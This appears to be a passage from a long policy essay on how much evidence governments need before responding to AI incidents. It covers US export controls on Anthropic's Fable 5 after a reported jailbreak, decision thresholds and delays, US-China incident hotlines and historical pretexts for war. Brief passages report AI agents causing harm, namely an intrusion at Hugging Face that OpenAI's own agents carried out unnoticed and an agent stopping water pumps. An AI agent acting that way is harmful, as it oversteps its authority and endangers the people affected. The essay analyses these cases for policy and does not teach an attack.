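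Export controls cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, even within the United States. A foreign engineer who copies a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such an exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions that support this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely is not an export. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none.

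Commerce had two possible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it enough questions, so access might amount to a slow release. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. The second is that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a restricted item. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who raised this possibility, wrote in Lawfare that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

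The order therefore probably had a strong legal basis for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary users. Its scope was also a problem, because Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia but restricted every foreigner in the world.

Legion LegalTech, a software company that depended on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rasser thought the company's most important argument was the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance.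 In February, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in a case where that doctrine was central.

No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit by the end of July, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order's legality is still unsettled, and Commerce could use the same powers again.

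A separate case shows how a court can test the government's reasons when it is able to examine them. In late August Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Lin could make this check without access to secret intelligence, by comparing what officials said they feared with how they behaved. But a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude under a related measure, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

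### Emergency regulation

Safety regulators can often act on less evidence than this. The head of the US Federal Aviation Administration may issue an order immediately, without notice, if they believe a safety emergency requires it. When the agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it cited wreckage and satellite data showing similarities between the two flights, and a possible shared cause, but did not claim to know why the aircraft had crashed. The law also requires the agency to open a proceeding on the emergency at once, so a slower examination follows the order.

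The European Union's nearest equivalent for a model like Fable 5 is slower. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine. Before asking the provider to reduce a risk instead, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, a recall is the more severe step but doesn't have to meet this test. It only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

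| Response | Proof required | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Unsettled; many lawyers favor "clear and convincing" | The state that says it was attacked |
| Countermeasures | No set standard, but the state answers for its mistakes | The state that says it was wronged |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause", based on specific facts | A committee of several departments |
| The letter of June 2026 | "Unacceptable risk" | The Commerce Department alone |
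| US aviation order | An official's opinion that an emergency exists | The aviation agency |
| EU request to reduce a model's risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | The European Commission |

### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows why different responses should require different amounts of proof. Let p be the probability that a report is true, W the loss from acting on a false report, and M the loss from ignoring a true one. A government that acts loses W only if the report is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If it does nothing, it loses M only if the report is true, so its expected loss is p × M.

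Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M. Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), so the government should act when

p > W / (W + M).

The numbers below are invented.

| Response | W | M | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on a data center | 50 | 10 | 50/60, or 0.83 |
| Sanctions on a foreign company | 20 | 10 | 20/30, or 0.67 |
| Temporary license rule | 2 | 10 | 2/12, or 0.17 |

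Suppose a government receives 100 reports, each with a 70 percent chance of being true. If it strikes every time, it will be wrong 30 times and lose 30 × 50 = 1,500. If it never strikes, it will ignore 70 true reports and lose 70 × 10 = 700. Striking is much worse, even though most of the reports are true. With the license rule, a 30 percent chance that each report is true is enough to justify acting, because acting every time loses 70 × 2 = 140 and never acting loses 30 × 10 = 300.

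Counting the same evidence twice can wrongly push a case over the threshold for sanctions. In the earlier example of an intruder who kept office hours in a rival's time zone, the clue raised the probability that a state was responsible to 0.56, which is too low for sanctions. Counting the clue twice produced a false figure of 0.79, which is high enough.

The rule is easy to misuse. The probability it uses must be for the claim that the response depends on. An AI agent had almost certainly stopped the water pumps, but a strike would have depended on the claim that the rival state had ordered the stoppage. M should include only the harm the response would prevent, so M is near zero for a strike that comes too late to stop anything. A government also has more than two options, so if a strike and a license rule both pass their thresholds, it should choose the one with the smaller expected loss.

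W is also easy to underestimate. The order of June 2026 was formally a license requirement, which sounds like the last row of the table, but it cut off every user of two models for 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that it also taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised borderless access. Z.ai must have started preparing the release earlier, so only the marketing can have been a response, but the loss of trust they describe is plausible.

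An official with weak evidence can therefore look for a response with a smaller W. Rasser proposes four levels of response: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, conditions on access for one that helps attackers moderately, temporary restrictions if people can get around the safeguards on a dangerous ability, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. In June, the first level might have meant requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days, which needs much less proof than a worldwide shutdown.

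### If the danger is catastrophic

Some people object that this arithmetic fails when an AI system might help kill millions of people. If M is 10,000 instead of 10, the threshold for the air strike falls from 0.83 to about 0.005. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly reasoned this way in 2001, saying that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

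The usual reply is that escalation makes W enormous as well. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed rival could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If W is also 10,000, the threshold is 0.5, and if W is four times as large as M, it is 0.8. Neither side can measure these numbers, so a threshold given to three decimal places is worthless. Still, the argument for precaution does not justify force unless its supporters can explain why the danger of war is much smaller than the danger from AI.

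The threshold also depends on how likely the response is to work. Bombing a data center does not remove copies of a model stored elsewhere. If the strike would prevent the catastrophe only one time in a hundred, M falls from 10,000 to 100. With W at its original 50, the threshold rises to 0.33.

The precautionary argument is much stronger for mild and reversible measures. Almost any report would justify a temporary license rule with W at 2 and M at 10,000. A government should still insist on some specific evidence. If it restricts a model whenever anyone raises an alarm, competitors and foreign intelligence services will learn to raise alarms, and the small losses will add up.

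Government lawyers made a related argument in the supply-chain case, telling Judge Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon had limited ability to evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). The description is fair, but it applies to every large model, so it could support caution about all of them and is not a reason to single out one company.

### Publishing the evidence

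A government that acts on secret evidence asks everyone else to trust it. Secrecy is often justified, as it was for the breaking of Japanese codes in 1941. Publishing a detailed description of a jailbreak would help more people use it. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not require a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyberattack.

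A government can protect its sources and still publish other facts. In Just Security, Egan urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat behind the June order, what Anthropic had to do to end it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. None of these would have revealed how the jailbreak worked. An ethics watchdog has sued for records of how the government reviews new models, which it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

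In early 2022 the United States tried publishing its conclusions before an incident happened. On 3 February officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for an invasion. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence, Price answered that the government had declassified the information. The reporter objected that a statement from Price was not evidence.

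Russia invaded on 24 February, but the video that officials had described never appeared. The disclosure may have stopped a real plan, or the intelligence may have been wrong. The invasion does not settle this, because Russia could have planned to invade without planning that video. Publishing the warning was still reasonable, since the main harm if it were false would have been some loss of US credibility. The warning also prepared people to be suspicious. On 18 February separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an urgent evacuation, and independent researchers found from the files' metadata that the leaders had recorded them two days earlier.

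Evidence can be wrong even when a state publishes it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite images and played intercepted conversations to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles. But because Powell had made specific claims in public, others could later check them one by one.

### Findings, expiry and repeal

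A government should write down its reasons before it acts, whatever it publishes. A useful finding includes the exact claim, the evidence for it, how likely officials think the claim is to be true, what they expect to lose if they are wrong, and what would change their minds. Kessler's assurance that officials had evaluated the risks came five weeks after the June letter. A finding dated 11 or 12 June, even a classified one, would have let members of Congress check that assurance.

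The government left similar gaps when it lifted the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it had a side in the dispute, but this part of its description is accurate. A foreign company on the Entity List has a clearer way to ask for relief than Anthropic had.

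Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government by making emergency orders expire by default. An agency would review a claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order, which would end unless the agency published or filed a written decision, backed by independent validation, within 30 days. He concedes that nobody can fully examine a model in 72 hours, but argues that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against tests it had already run. His deadline would have forced Commerce to explain the June controls, but it would not have shortened them, because they ended after 18 days.

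An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, yet presidents kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Officials who want to extend an order should have to show new evidence, or explain why the old evidence still holds.

The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution also had an expiry clause, but a weak one. It was to end when the president decided that peace and security in the region were reasonably assured, or when Congress voted to end it. No president made that decision, and Congress did not repeal the resolution until January 1971, nearly three years after senators publicly questioned McNamara about the attack. By then Richard Nixon's administration said it no longer needed the resolution, because the president could rely on his power as commander in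 chief to protect the troops already in Vietnam. American forces stayed for another two years.

A 60-day limit would have brought the resolution back to Congress in early October 1964. By then, the search after the similar alarm on 18 September had found no wreckage. Congress might have renewed the resolution anyway, a month before a presidential election, but its members would have had a reason to ask what the ships had been shooting at in August.

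## How long to wait before responding

Governments took between half a day and nine weeks to respond to the incidents below, and the longest wait did not produce the best answer.

| Incident | First report | Response | Time to response | Time to a reliable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maine* | 15 February 1898 | Congress demands that Spain leave Cuba | 64 days | None that experts agree on; the naval court blamed a mine after 34 days |
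| Gulf of Tonkin | 21:40, 4 August 1964 | Aircraft take off to bomb North Vietnam | 12 h 50 min | About 36 years in secret, 41 in public |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 16 July 2026 | Members of Congress ask OpenAI for a briefing | 15 days | 5 days for who ran the agents; 41 for OpenAI's technical report |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 11 June 2026 | The United States imposes export controls | About 1 day | The government has published none |

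A delay helps only if someone uses it to collect evidence that could change the decision. Sampson's court had a month in 1898 but took little advice from engineers, and another month of the same work would probably have produced the same answer. In the Gulf of Tonkin, one more day might have been enough for a daylight search and a comparison of the two translations. An official who asks for time should therefore say what evidence is expected and when.

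### Treaties that required a delay

William Jennings Bryan, President Woodrow Wilson's first Secretary of State, believed that a long enough pause would let tempers cool and prevent most wars. In 1913 and 1914 he signed 30 treaties based on this idea. If diplomats could not settle a dispute, the two countries would send it to a standing commission of five members, which had up to a year to report. Neither country could declare war or start fighting until the commission reported. Afterward, both were free to do as they liked.

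Bryan's treaties were stricter than the Hague rules on commissions of inquiry because they had no exception for disputes about honor or vital interests. Britain, France, Russia and Spain signed, but Germany did not. When a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted Wilson to offer Germany the same kind of inquiry anyway. Wilson sent a stern protest instead, and Bryan resigned in June.

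No government ever used one of the treaties to hold off a war. The United States and Chile did use theirs in the early 1990s, to settle claims over a car bomb that Chilean agents had planted in Washington in 1976. It killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. The commission decided only how much Chile should pay, about $2.6 million. At least one treaty was therefore still valid after 75 years. Most of the treaties fell out of use because governments stopped appointing commissioners and turned to newer institutions.

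The League of Nations was the most important of these. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, if a dispute was likely to cause a rupture, members had to submit it to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. They promised not to go to war until three months after the decision or report. Since the Council had six months to report, a country might have to wait nine months.

The clearest test of the League's waiting rule began in December 1934, when Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at the wells of Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland, and each side blamed the other. Arbitrators reported on 3 September 1935 that neither government was to blame. Article 12 of the League Covenant required Italy to wait until at least December, but it invaded Ethiopia on 3 October. The Council found Italy in breach, and the League imposed economic sanctions, which did not stop the conquest. Italy had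 spent much of the delay shipping troops to East Africa, so the wait helped Italy more than Ethiopia.

The League did better with a smaller war. In October 1925 Greece invaded Bulgaria three days after a shooting at the border. The Council told both sides to stop, Greek troops left within about a week, and Greece paid compensation after an inquiry. But Greece was a small country, and the great powers on the Council agreed with one another.

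Article 12 ended with the League in 1946. The United Nations Charter bans most uses of force instead of postponing them, but it sets no waiting period for a state that says it is defending itself. How long to wait is now mostly up to the government that believes it was attacked.

### What the public will accept

Leaders often say that voters would not tolerate a delay. Researchers can partly test this claim with survey experiments, in which they describe the same attack to everyone but vary one detail, such as how sure investigators are of the culprit.

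In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied the type of attack, the damage, how certain the attribution was and how long the attribution took. People were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was uncertain, while the scale of the damage made little difference. Sarah Kreps and Debak Das found in 2017 that Americans were more willing to support a range of responses when both political parties accepted the attribution. But deaths had a much larger effect on support for air strikes than agreement between the parties did.

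Ryan Shandler and colleagues also found that deaths mattered when they showed television news reports of invented attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong demands for retaliation, and anger explained these demands better than fear did. Hedgecock and Sukin's result on damage is hard to reconcile with the finding about deaths, perhaps because the studies described different attacks. A cautious official would conclude that doubt about the culprit may allow some delay, but probably less once people have died.

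In wargames run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. This hints at how people might respond to accidents involving machines, but it may only mean that they care less about machines than about pilots. It does not show that they would forgive a rival whose AI system had killed someone by mistake.

In these experiments the researchers tell people how certain the attribution is, but in a real crisis people hear this from officials, who can leave out the doubts. After Johnson told Americans about the attack of 4 August 1964 and the air strikes that followed, approval of his handling of Vietnam rose from 42 to 72 percent in a Harris poll. Respondents had not heard about Captain Herrick's doubts, so the poll cannot show whether they would have accepted a delay had they known.

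### When waiting is cheaper

An invented example shows how to compare waiting with acting. Officials receive a report that a rival state is using AI agents to attack their country's hospitals, and they think it is 90% likely to be true. A strike on the rival would do 50 units of harm if the report is false. An inquiry would take five days to settle whether the report is true.

If the government strikes now, its expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. If it waits, it avoids a mistaken strike but suffers five more days of harm if the attack is real. At 1 unit of harm a day, its expected loss is 0.9 × 5 × 1 = 4.5, so waiting is slightly better. At 1.5 units a day, the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 5 × 1.5 = 6.75, so striking now is better.

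To find the dividing line, let p be the probability that the report is true, W the cost of striking on a false one, d the daily harm from a real attack and t the number of days the inquiry takes. Waiting is better when p × d × t is less than (1 − p) × W. Dividing both sides by p × t gives

d < (1 − p) × W / (p × t).

Here the right-hand side is 5/4.5, or about 1.1 units of harm a day.

A temporary measure can change the answer. Suppose the hospitals disconnect their most exposed systems, which halves the daily harm.

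| Daily harm from a real attack | Strike now | Wait five days | Wait with the temporary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 6.75 | 3.375 |
| 3 | 5 | 13.5 | 6.75 |

At 1.5 units a day, waiting is now the better choice if the temporary measure does less than 5 − 3.375 = 1.625 units of harm. That harm could be considerable, because disconnecting the systems may delay treatment. At 3 units a day, waiting is not worthwhile even with the temporary measure.

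The probability of 0.9 is above the earlier threshold of 0.83 for an air strike. But that threshold was based on a choice between striking and doing nothing, and a government may also be able to wait.

The example also assumes a perfect inquiry. If the inquiry exposed only 60 percent of false reports, the government would still strike by mistake in 4 percent of cases, which adds 0.04 × 50 = 2 to the expected loss from waiting. At 1 unit of harm a day, the total would be 6.5, and striking now would be better. With the temporary measure, it would be 4.25, and waiting would be better. A government that cannot trust its investigators therefore gains less from a delay, though it could use the time to find better ones.

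The calculation also assumes that a strike would end the harm at once. It might not, because the agents could be running on rented computers in several other countries. In that case, the hospitals would suffer the same harm whether the state struck immediately or waited.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues, in discussing Fable 5, that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The argument is strong for a model whose weights are about to become public, because a day's delay could do as much harm as a year's. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because a shutdown would cut off attackers' access, though they could keep whatever they had already learned. Officials in June could have asked how much an attacker was likely to gain from Fable 5 over one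 weekend.

### Two plans for the first 72 hours

Rasser's proposed agency would spend the first 72 hours on what he calls "claim triage" and issue a written decision within 30 days. If it had existed in June, it would have checked whether Amazon's technique worked and whether it gave attackers anything new.

That seems feasible, since Anthropic reported a first comparison with other models on the night of the order. If the agency had started when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary on Thursday 11 June, it would have finished by Sunday, and an order that day would have come two days later than the real one. In the meantime, the agency could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique voluntarily, though Anthropic might have refused if it thought the problem was minor.

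The 72 hours depend on earlier work. Rasser also wants a 30-day review of each powerful model before its release, so that the agency already knows what the model can do. He points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers. But by his count it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. It would also have no earlier test results to use if an incident involved a model it had never tested, as could easily have happened with OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion. In that case, three days might be enough to confirm that an incident had happened, but not to judge how dangerous the model was.

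Another proposal divides the first 72 hours by task. For the first six hours, the developer only preserves evidence. By the end of the first day, it writes a preliminary report that separates what people observed from what they inferred, and an outside evaluator checks it. On the second day, experts present the competing explanations and officials decide what to do. Public statements follow on the third day. If another country might be involved, officials use a prearranged technical channel to contact it before they blame anyone publicly.

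The private contact is the most useful part, because a government that has publicly accused a rival will find it embarrassing to withdraw the accusation, and the rival will find it harder to admit an accident. The message could prompt a guilty party to destroy its logs. The accusing government can reduce this risk by first asking the other side to publish hashes of the relevant files, although a state that had planned the attack could refuse or prepare false ones.

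The timetable fits some incidents poorly. Seventy-two hours after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, nobody had connected it to OpenAI. A government that had set itself a third-day deadline for naming a culprit would have had to guess. It would have done better to announce that day that the operator was still unknown and to set a date for the next update.

### Channels between Washington and Beijing

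So far, such a channel between the United States and China exists mainly as an agreement. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) called for one. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later produced a joint commitment.

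| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments agreed in September to set it up |
| Regular AI talks | First session held in September; the next was due in November |
| Crisis communication between the two militaries | Both sides agreed to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Human involvement in major military action | Trump and Xi agreed to it in November, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

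The first three appear in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

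The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", short for the administration's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents. The difference may be only stylistic, but if American officials took "SI" to mean just the most powerful models, they might see no need to report an accident involving an ordinary model, even if Chinese officials expected to hear about it.

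Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. This would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were responsible, so the US government would have had nothing to report. The injured country needs to be able to ask the other government about an incident, giving times and network addresses, and get an answer from the companies that hold the logs. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), said private companies were one element missing from the plan.

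A call to the other government might also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from the American Secretary of Defense. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the minister might have used the call to explain that.

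The first session of the AI talks took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives the talks access to senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them just when an incident made them necessary. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that in October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure channel modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A separate line with its own staff would be less exposed to trade disputes.

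Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries do not need to trust each other first. The use of the Moscow hotline in June 1967 supports his view. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which Moscow backed Israel's opponents, and the United States sent aircraft toward the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet officers could compare the message with what the aircraft did, so they did not have to take his word for it.

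For AI incidents, the two governments could make messages easier to check by agreeing in advance on a short form that lists the time of the event, the systems affected, the AI model involved (if known) and what the sender is requesting. They could also practice with invented incidents to find problems, such as a missing telephone number, before a real incident occurs.

### Attacks that leave no time

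The speed of AI agents is a good argument for fast defense, but a much weaker one for fast retaliation. People who object to waiting argue that an agent can try thousands of steps while an official is reading the first report, and that a government that waits for an inquiry may have nothing left to protect.

Defense means stopping the harm, for example by blocking network addresses, canceling passwords or shutting down a machine. The defender usually doesn't need to know who is responsible. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by 13 July, eight days before the public learned whose agents were behind it. Once the attack had stopped, d in the calculation above was close to zero, and waiting five days for OpenAI's admission added almost no harm.

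Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a hypothetical attack in which someone outside any government uses a jailbroken version of Fable 5 to knock out a large part of the American power grid. The grid's operators would have to isolate the damaged section within minutes, but they could do so without knowing who was responsible. Only a decision to punish someone would require that knowledge, and that decision could wait until power was restored.

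Some defensive acts are harder to classify because they can harm bystanders. A government might want to disable the computer an attack is coming from, but that computer may belong to a hospital in a third country. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an approaching fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Automatic responses should therefore be limited to reversible steps on the defender's own systems. Anything that does damage elsewhere needs more evidence, even if officials call it defense.

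Retaliation may be urgent too. A government might expect a second attack that would destroy its ability to respond, or fear that a long delay would encourage more attacks. International law also expects self-defense to follow an attack reasonably soon, but that can mean weeks. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few governments complained that it had waited too long.

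The fear of losing the ability to respond is strongest with nuclear weapons, where a commander may have only minutes. CNAS (2022) warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically, and noted that human judgment had averted some of the worst false alarms of the Cold War. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had very little time but could still consider whether the report made sense. He called it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

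China and the United States have accepted part of this argument. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* notes that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear war. The November 2026 agreement would cover more kinds of weapons. Bessent said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The word "major" leaves room for small automatic responses that could escalate.

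Human involvement does not guarantee time to think. A person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation will usually approve it. People made every decision in Washington on 4 August 1964, and they had several hours. A more useful rule would set a minimum wait before retaliating for an attack that has already ended, and would require someone to spend that time looking for evidence that the report of the attack is wrong.

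## Whether verification restrains a government that wants to act

A careful inquiry may change little if a government has already decided to act. On 9 May 1846 President James Polk told his cabinet that he would ask Congress for war with Mexico, citing unpaid debts and Mexico's refusal to receive an American envoy. That evening he learned that Mexican troops had attacked American soldiers near the Rio Grande. He rewrote his message around the attack, and Congress declared war within days. Gurantz (2024) notes in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* that Polk called the attack unprovoked and did not mention that the American soldiers had moved into disputed territory. An investigator could have corrected this account, but Polk had been ready to ask for war before he learned of the attack.

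If most governments behave like this, better verification only changes the reason they give for going to war. Still, the attack helped Polk. His navy secretary, George Bancroft, had wanted to wait until Mexico struck first, and members of Congress found it much harder to vote against a war once American troops were under fire.

### Crises that leaders use to justify a war

The political scientist Lebow, in *Between Peace and War*, calls such episodes "justification of hostility" crises. In an ordinary crisis of brinkmanship, a government threatens war and hopes the other side will back down. In a justification of hostility crisis, the leaders have already chosen war and hope the other side will refuse. Lebow describes a pattern of five steps:

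- they use a provocation to arouse public opinion;
- they respond with demands that the other side cannot accept;
- they defend the demands by appealing to widely accepted principles;
- they deny or play down their real aims;
- they treat the refusal as their reason for war.

Austria-Hungary followed this pattern closely in July 1914. It sent Serbia ten demands after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and declared war even though Serbia accepted nine, some with reservations.

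Gurantz thinks Lebow exaggerates by making this a separate kind of crisis, because leaders who would prefer a settlement also prepare excuses in case they don't get one. He adds that leaders can convince themselves of a convenient claim, so outsiders often can't tell a pretext from a sincere mistake. Observers can see Lebow's five steps as they happen, but his definition depends on when the leaders decided on war, which historians may need decades to find out.

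### The reasons states gave for war

Governments would not work so hard on their excuses for war if nobody cared about them. In *War Manifestos*, Hathaway, Holste and colleagues collected more than 350 public documents from 1492 to 1945 giving rulers' legal reasons for war. Of the 332 manifestos they analyzed, 72.3 percent cited self-defense, and 40.7 percent gave it as the main reason. About half cited broken treaties. Only 5.1 percent mentioned unpaid debts, and none gave them as the main reason.

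Lebow's data on wars since 1648, in *The Past and Future of War*, show by contrast that great powers and rising powers seldom fought mainly for security. They fought far more often for standing, meaning their rank among other states.

The difference between these findings does not measure how often governments lied. The manifestos include replies from rulers under threat, who had good reason to claim self-defense. Self-defense also covered much more then than it does under the United Nations Charter. Lebow's conclusion applies only to the more powerful states and rests on his judgments about their motives.

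Hathaway and colleagues argue that the reasons mattered even when insincere. A ruler who wanted a neighbor's land had to claim that the neighbor had broken some recognized rule, and the neighbor could answer in public. Most of the answers they studied were followed by war, but a few led to a settlement. In 1790 Spain agreed to compensate Britain for ships it had seized near Vancouver Island. In 1842 Britain expressed regret for having sent men into New York State to burn the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels.

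An ally had no duty to help in an unjust war, so a convincing answer could also deprive an aggressor of its allies. The settlements are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, since the rulers who settled may never have wanted to fight.

### Whether democratic leaders can deceive their voters

Elected leaders may have more to fear from an inquiry than kings did, because voters can remove them. The American political scientists John Schuessler and Dan Reiter disagree about whether this risk stops elected leaders from deceiving the public.

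Schuessler (2010), in *The Deception Dividend*, argued that leaders who expect a bitter debate about a war avoid the debate by shifting the blame for hostilities onto the enemy. He thought Franklin Roosevelt did this in 1941, and that such deception may sometimes serve the national interest. *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War*, an exchange published by McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013), sets out Reiter's answer that rival parties, professional officials and open debate are likely to expose a lie, and that the fear of exposure deters leaders from telling one. In Reiter's account, Roosevelt's policies were public and popular, and Roosevelt chose not to stir up anger at Germany after five naval incidents.

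In *Deceit on the Road to War*, Schuessler (2015) extended his argument to Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush. He distinguished blame-shifting from overselling, or exaggerating the stakes, and expected leaders to rely more on blame-shifting when a war is more contentious. Reviewers in *Roundtable 9-21* (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, 2017) raised several objections. Jonathan Caverley thought Schuessler had, if anything, underestimated how much presidents deceive, and concluded from Schuessler's cases that voters punish leaders for losing wars, not for lying about them. David Greenberg thought the charge against Roosevelt went too far, because Germany was the aggressor even though Roosevelt exaggerated the attack on the destroyer *Greer*.

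Three American wars are too few to settle this. Roosevelt's misleading speech about the *Greer* is evidence against Reiter's argument, because the institutions he relies on did not deter it. Such institutions can deter a lie only if exposure comes soon enough to matter, and the public waited years for the truth about the Gulf of Tonkin. If Reiter is right about what leaders fear, faster verification should deter more of them from lying, provided someone is free to publish the result.

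### Cuba and the *Maine*

Historians have proposed several causes for the war of 1898. Walter LaFeber emphasized the search for foreign markets, and Ernest May emphasized public pressure on President McKinley. John Offner argued that the Cuban rebels would accept only independence, which no Spanish government could grant without falling from power. Louis Pérez thought the US government wanted to prevent a Cuban victory that it did not control. None of them thinks the explosion of the USS Maine alone explains the war.

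There is good evidence that the quarrel was mainly about Cuba. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, some State Department officials already favored intervention after a riot in Havana on 12 January, a month before the *Maine* blew up. On 17 March Senator Redfield Proctor told the Senate that Cubans were starving in Spanish camps, and that the loss of the *Maine* was not his strongest reason for concern. His speech persuaded many doubters. Later that month McKinley mainly demanded a truce with the rebels and an end to the camps. His war message gave four grounds for intervening: humanity, the safety of Americans in Cuba, trade, and the danger that disorder on the island posed to the United States. He used the *Maine* to illustrate the last one.

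The explosion probably affected when the war began, because the demand for war became overwhelming only after the naval court blamed a mine. If the court had reported within a week that the cause was a fire, or that it couldn't determine the cause, the war would probably have come later.

A delay of even two months would have lasted into Cuba's rainy season, when yellow fever made an invasion so dangerous that the Army's commander wanted to wait until autumn. Spain would have had more time to make Cuba's new system of self-government work. If Offner is right, it would probably have failed anyway, because the rebels had rejected it. It is less clear whether McKinley could have restrained Congress all summer with an election coming in November.

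### Johnson and the draft resolution

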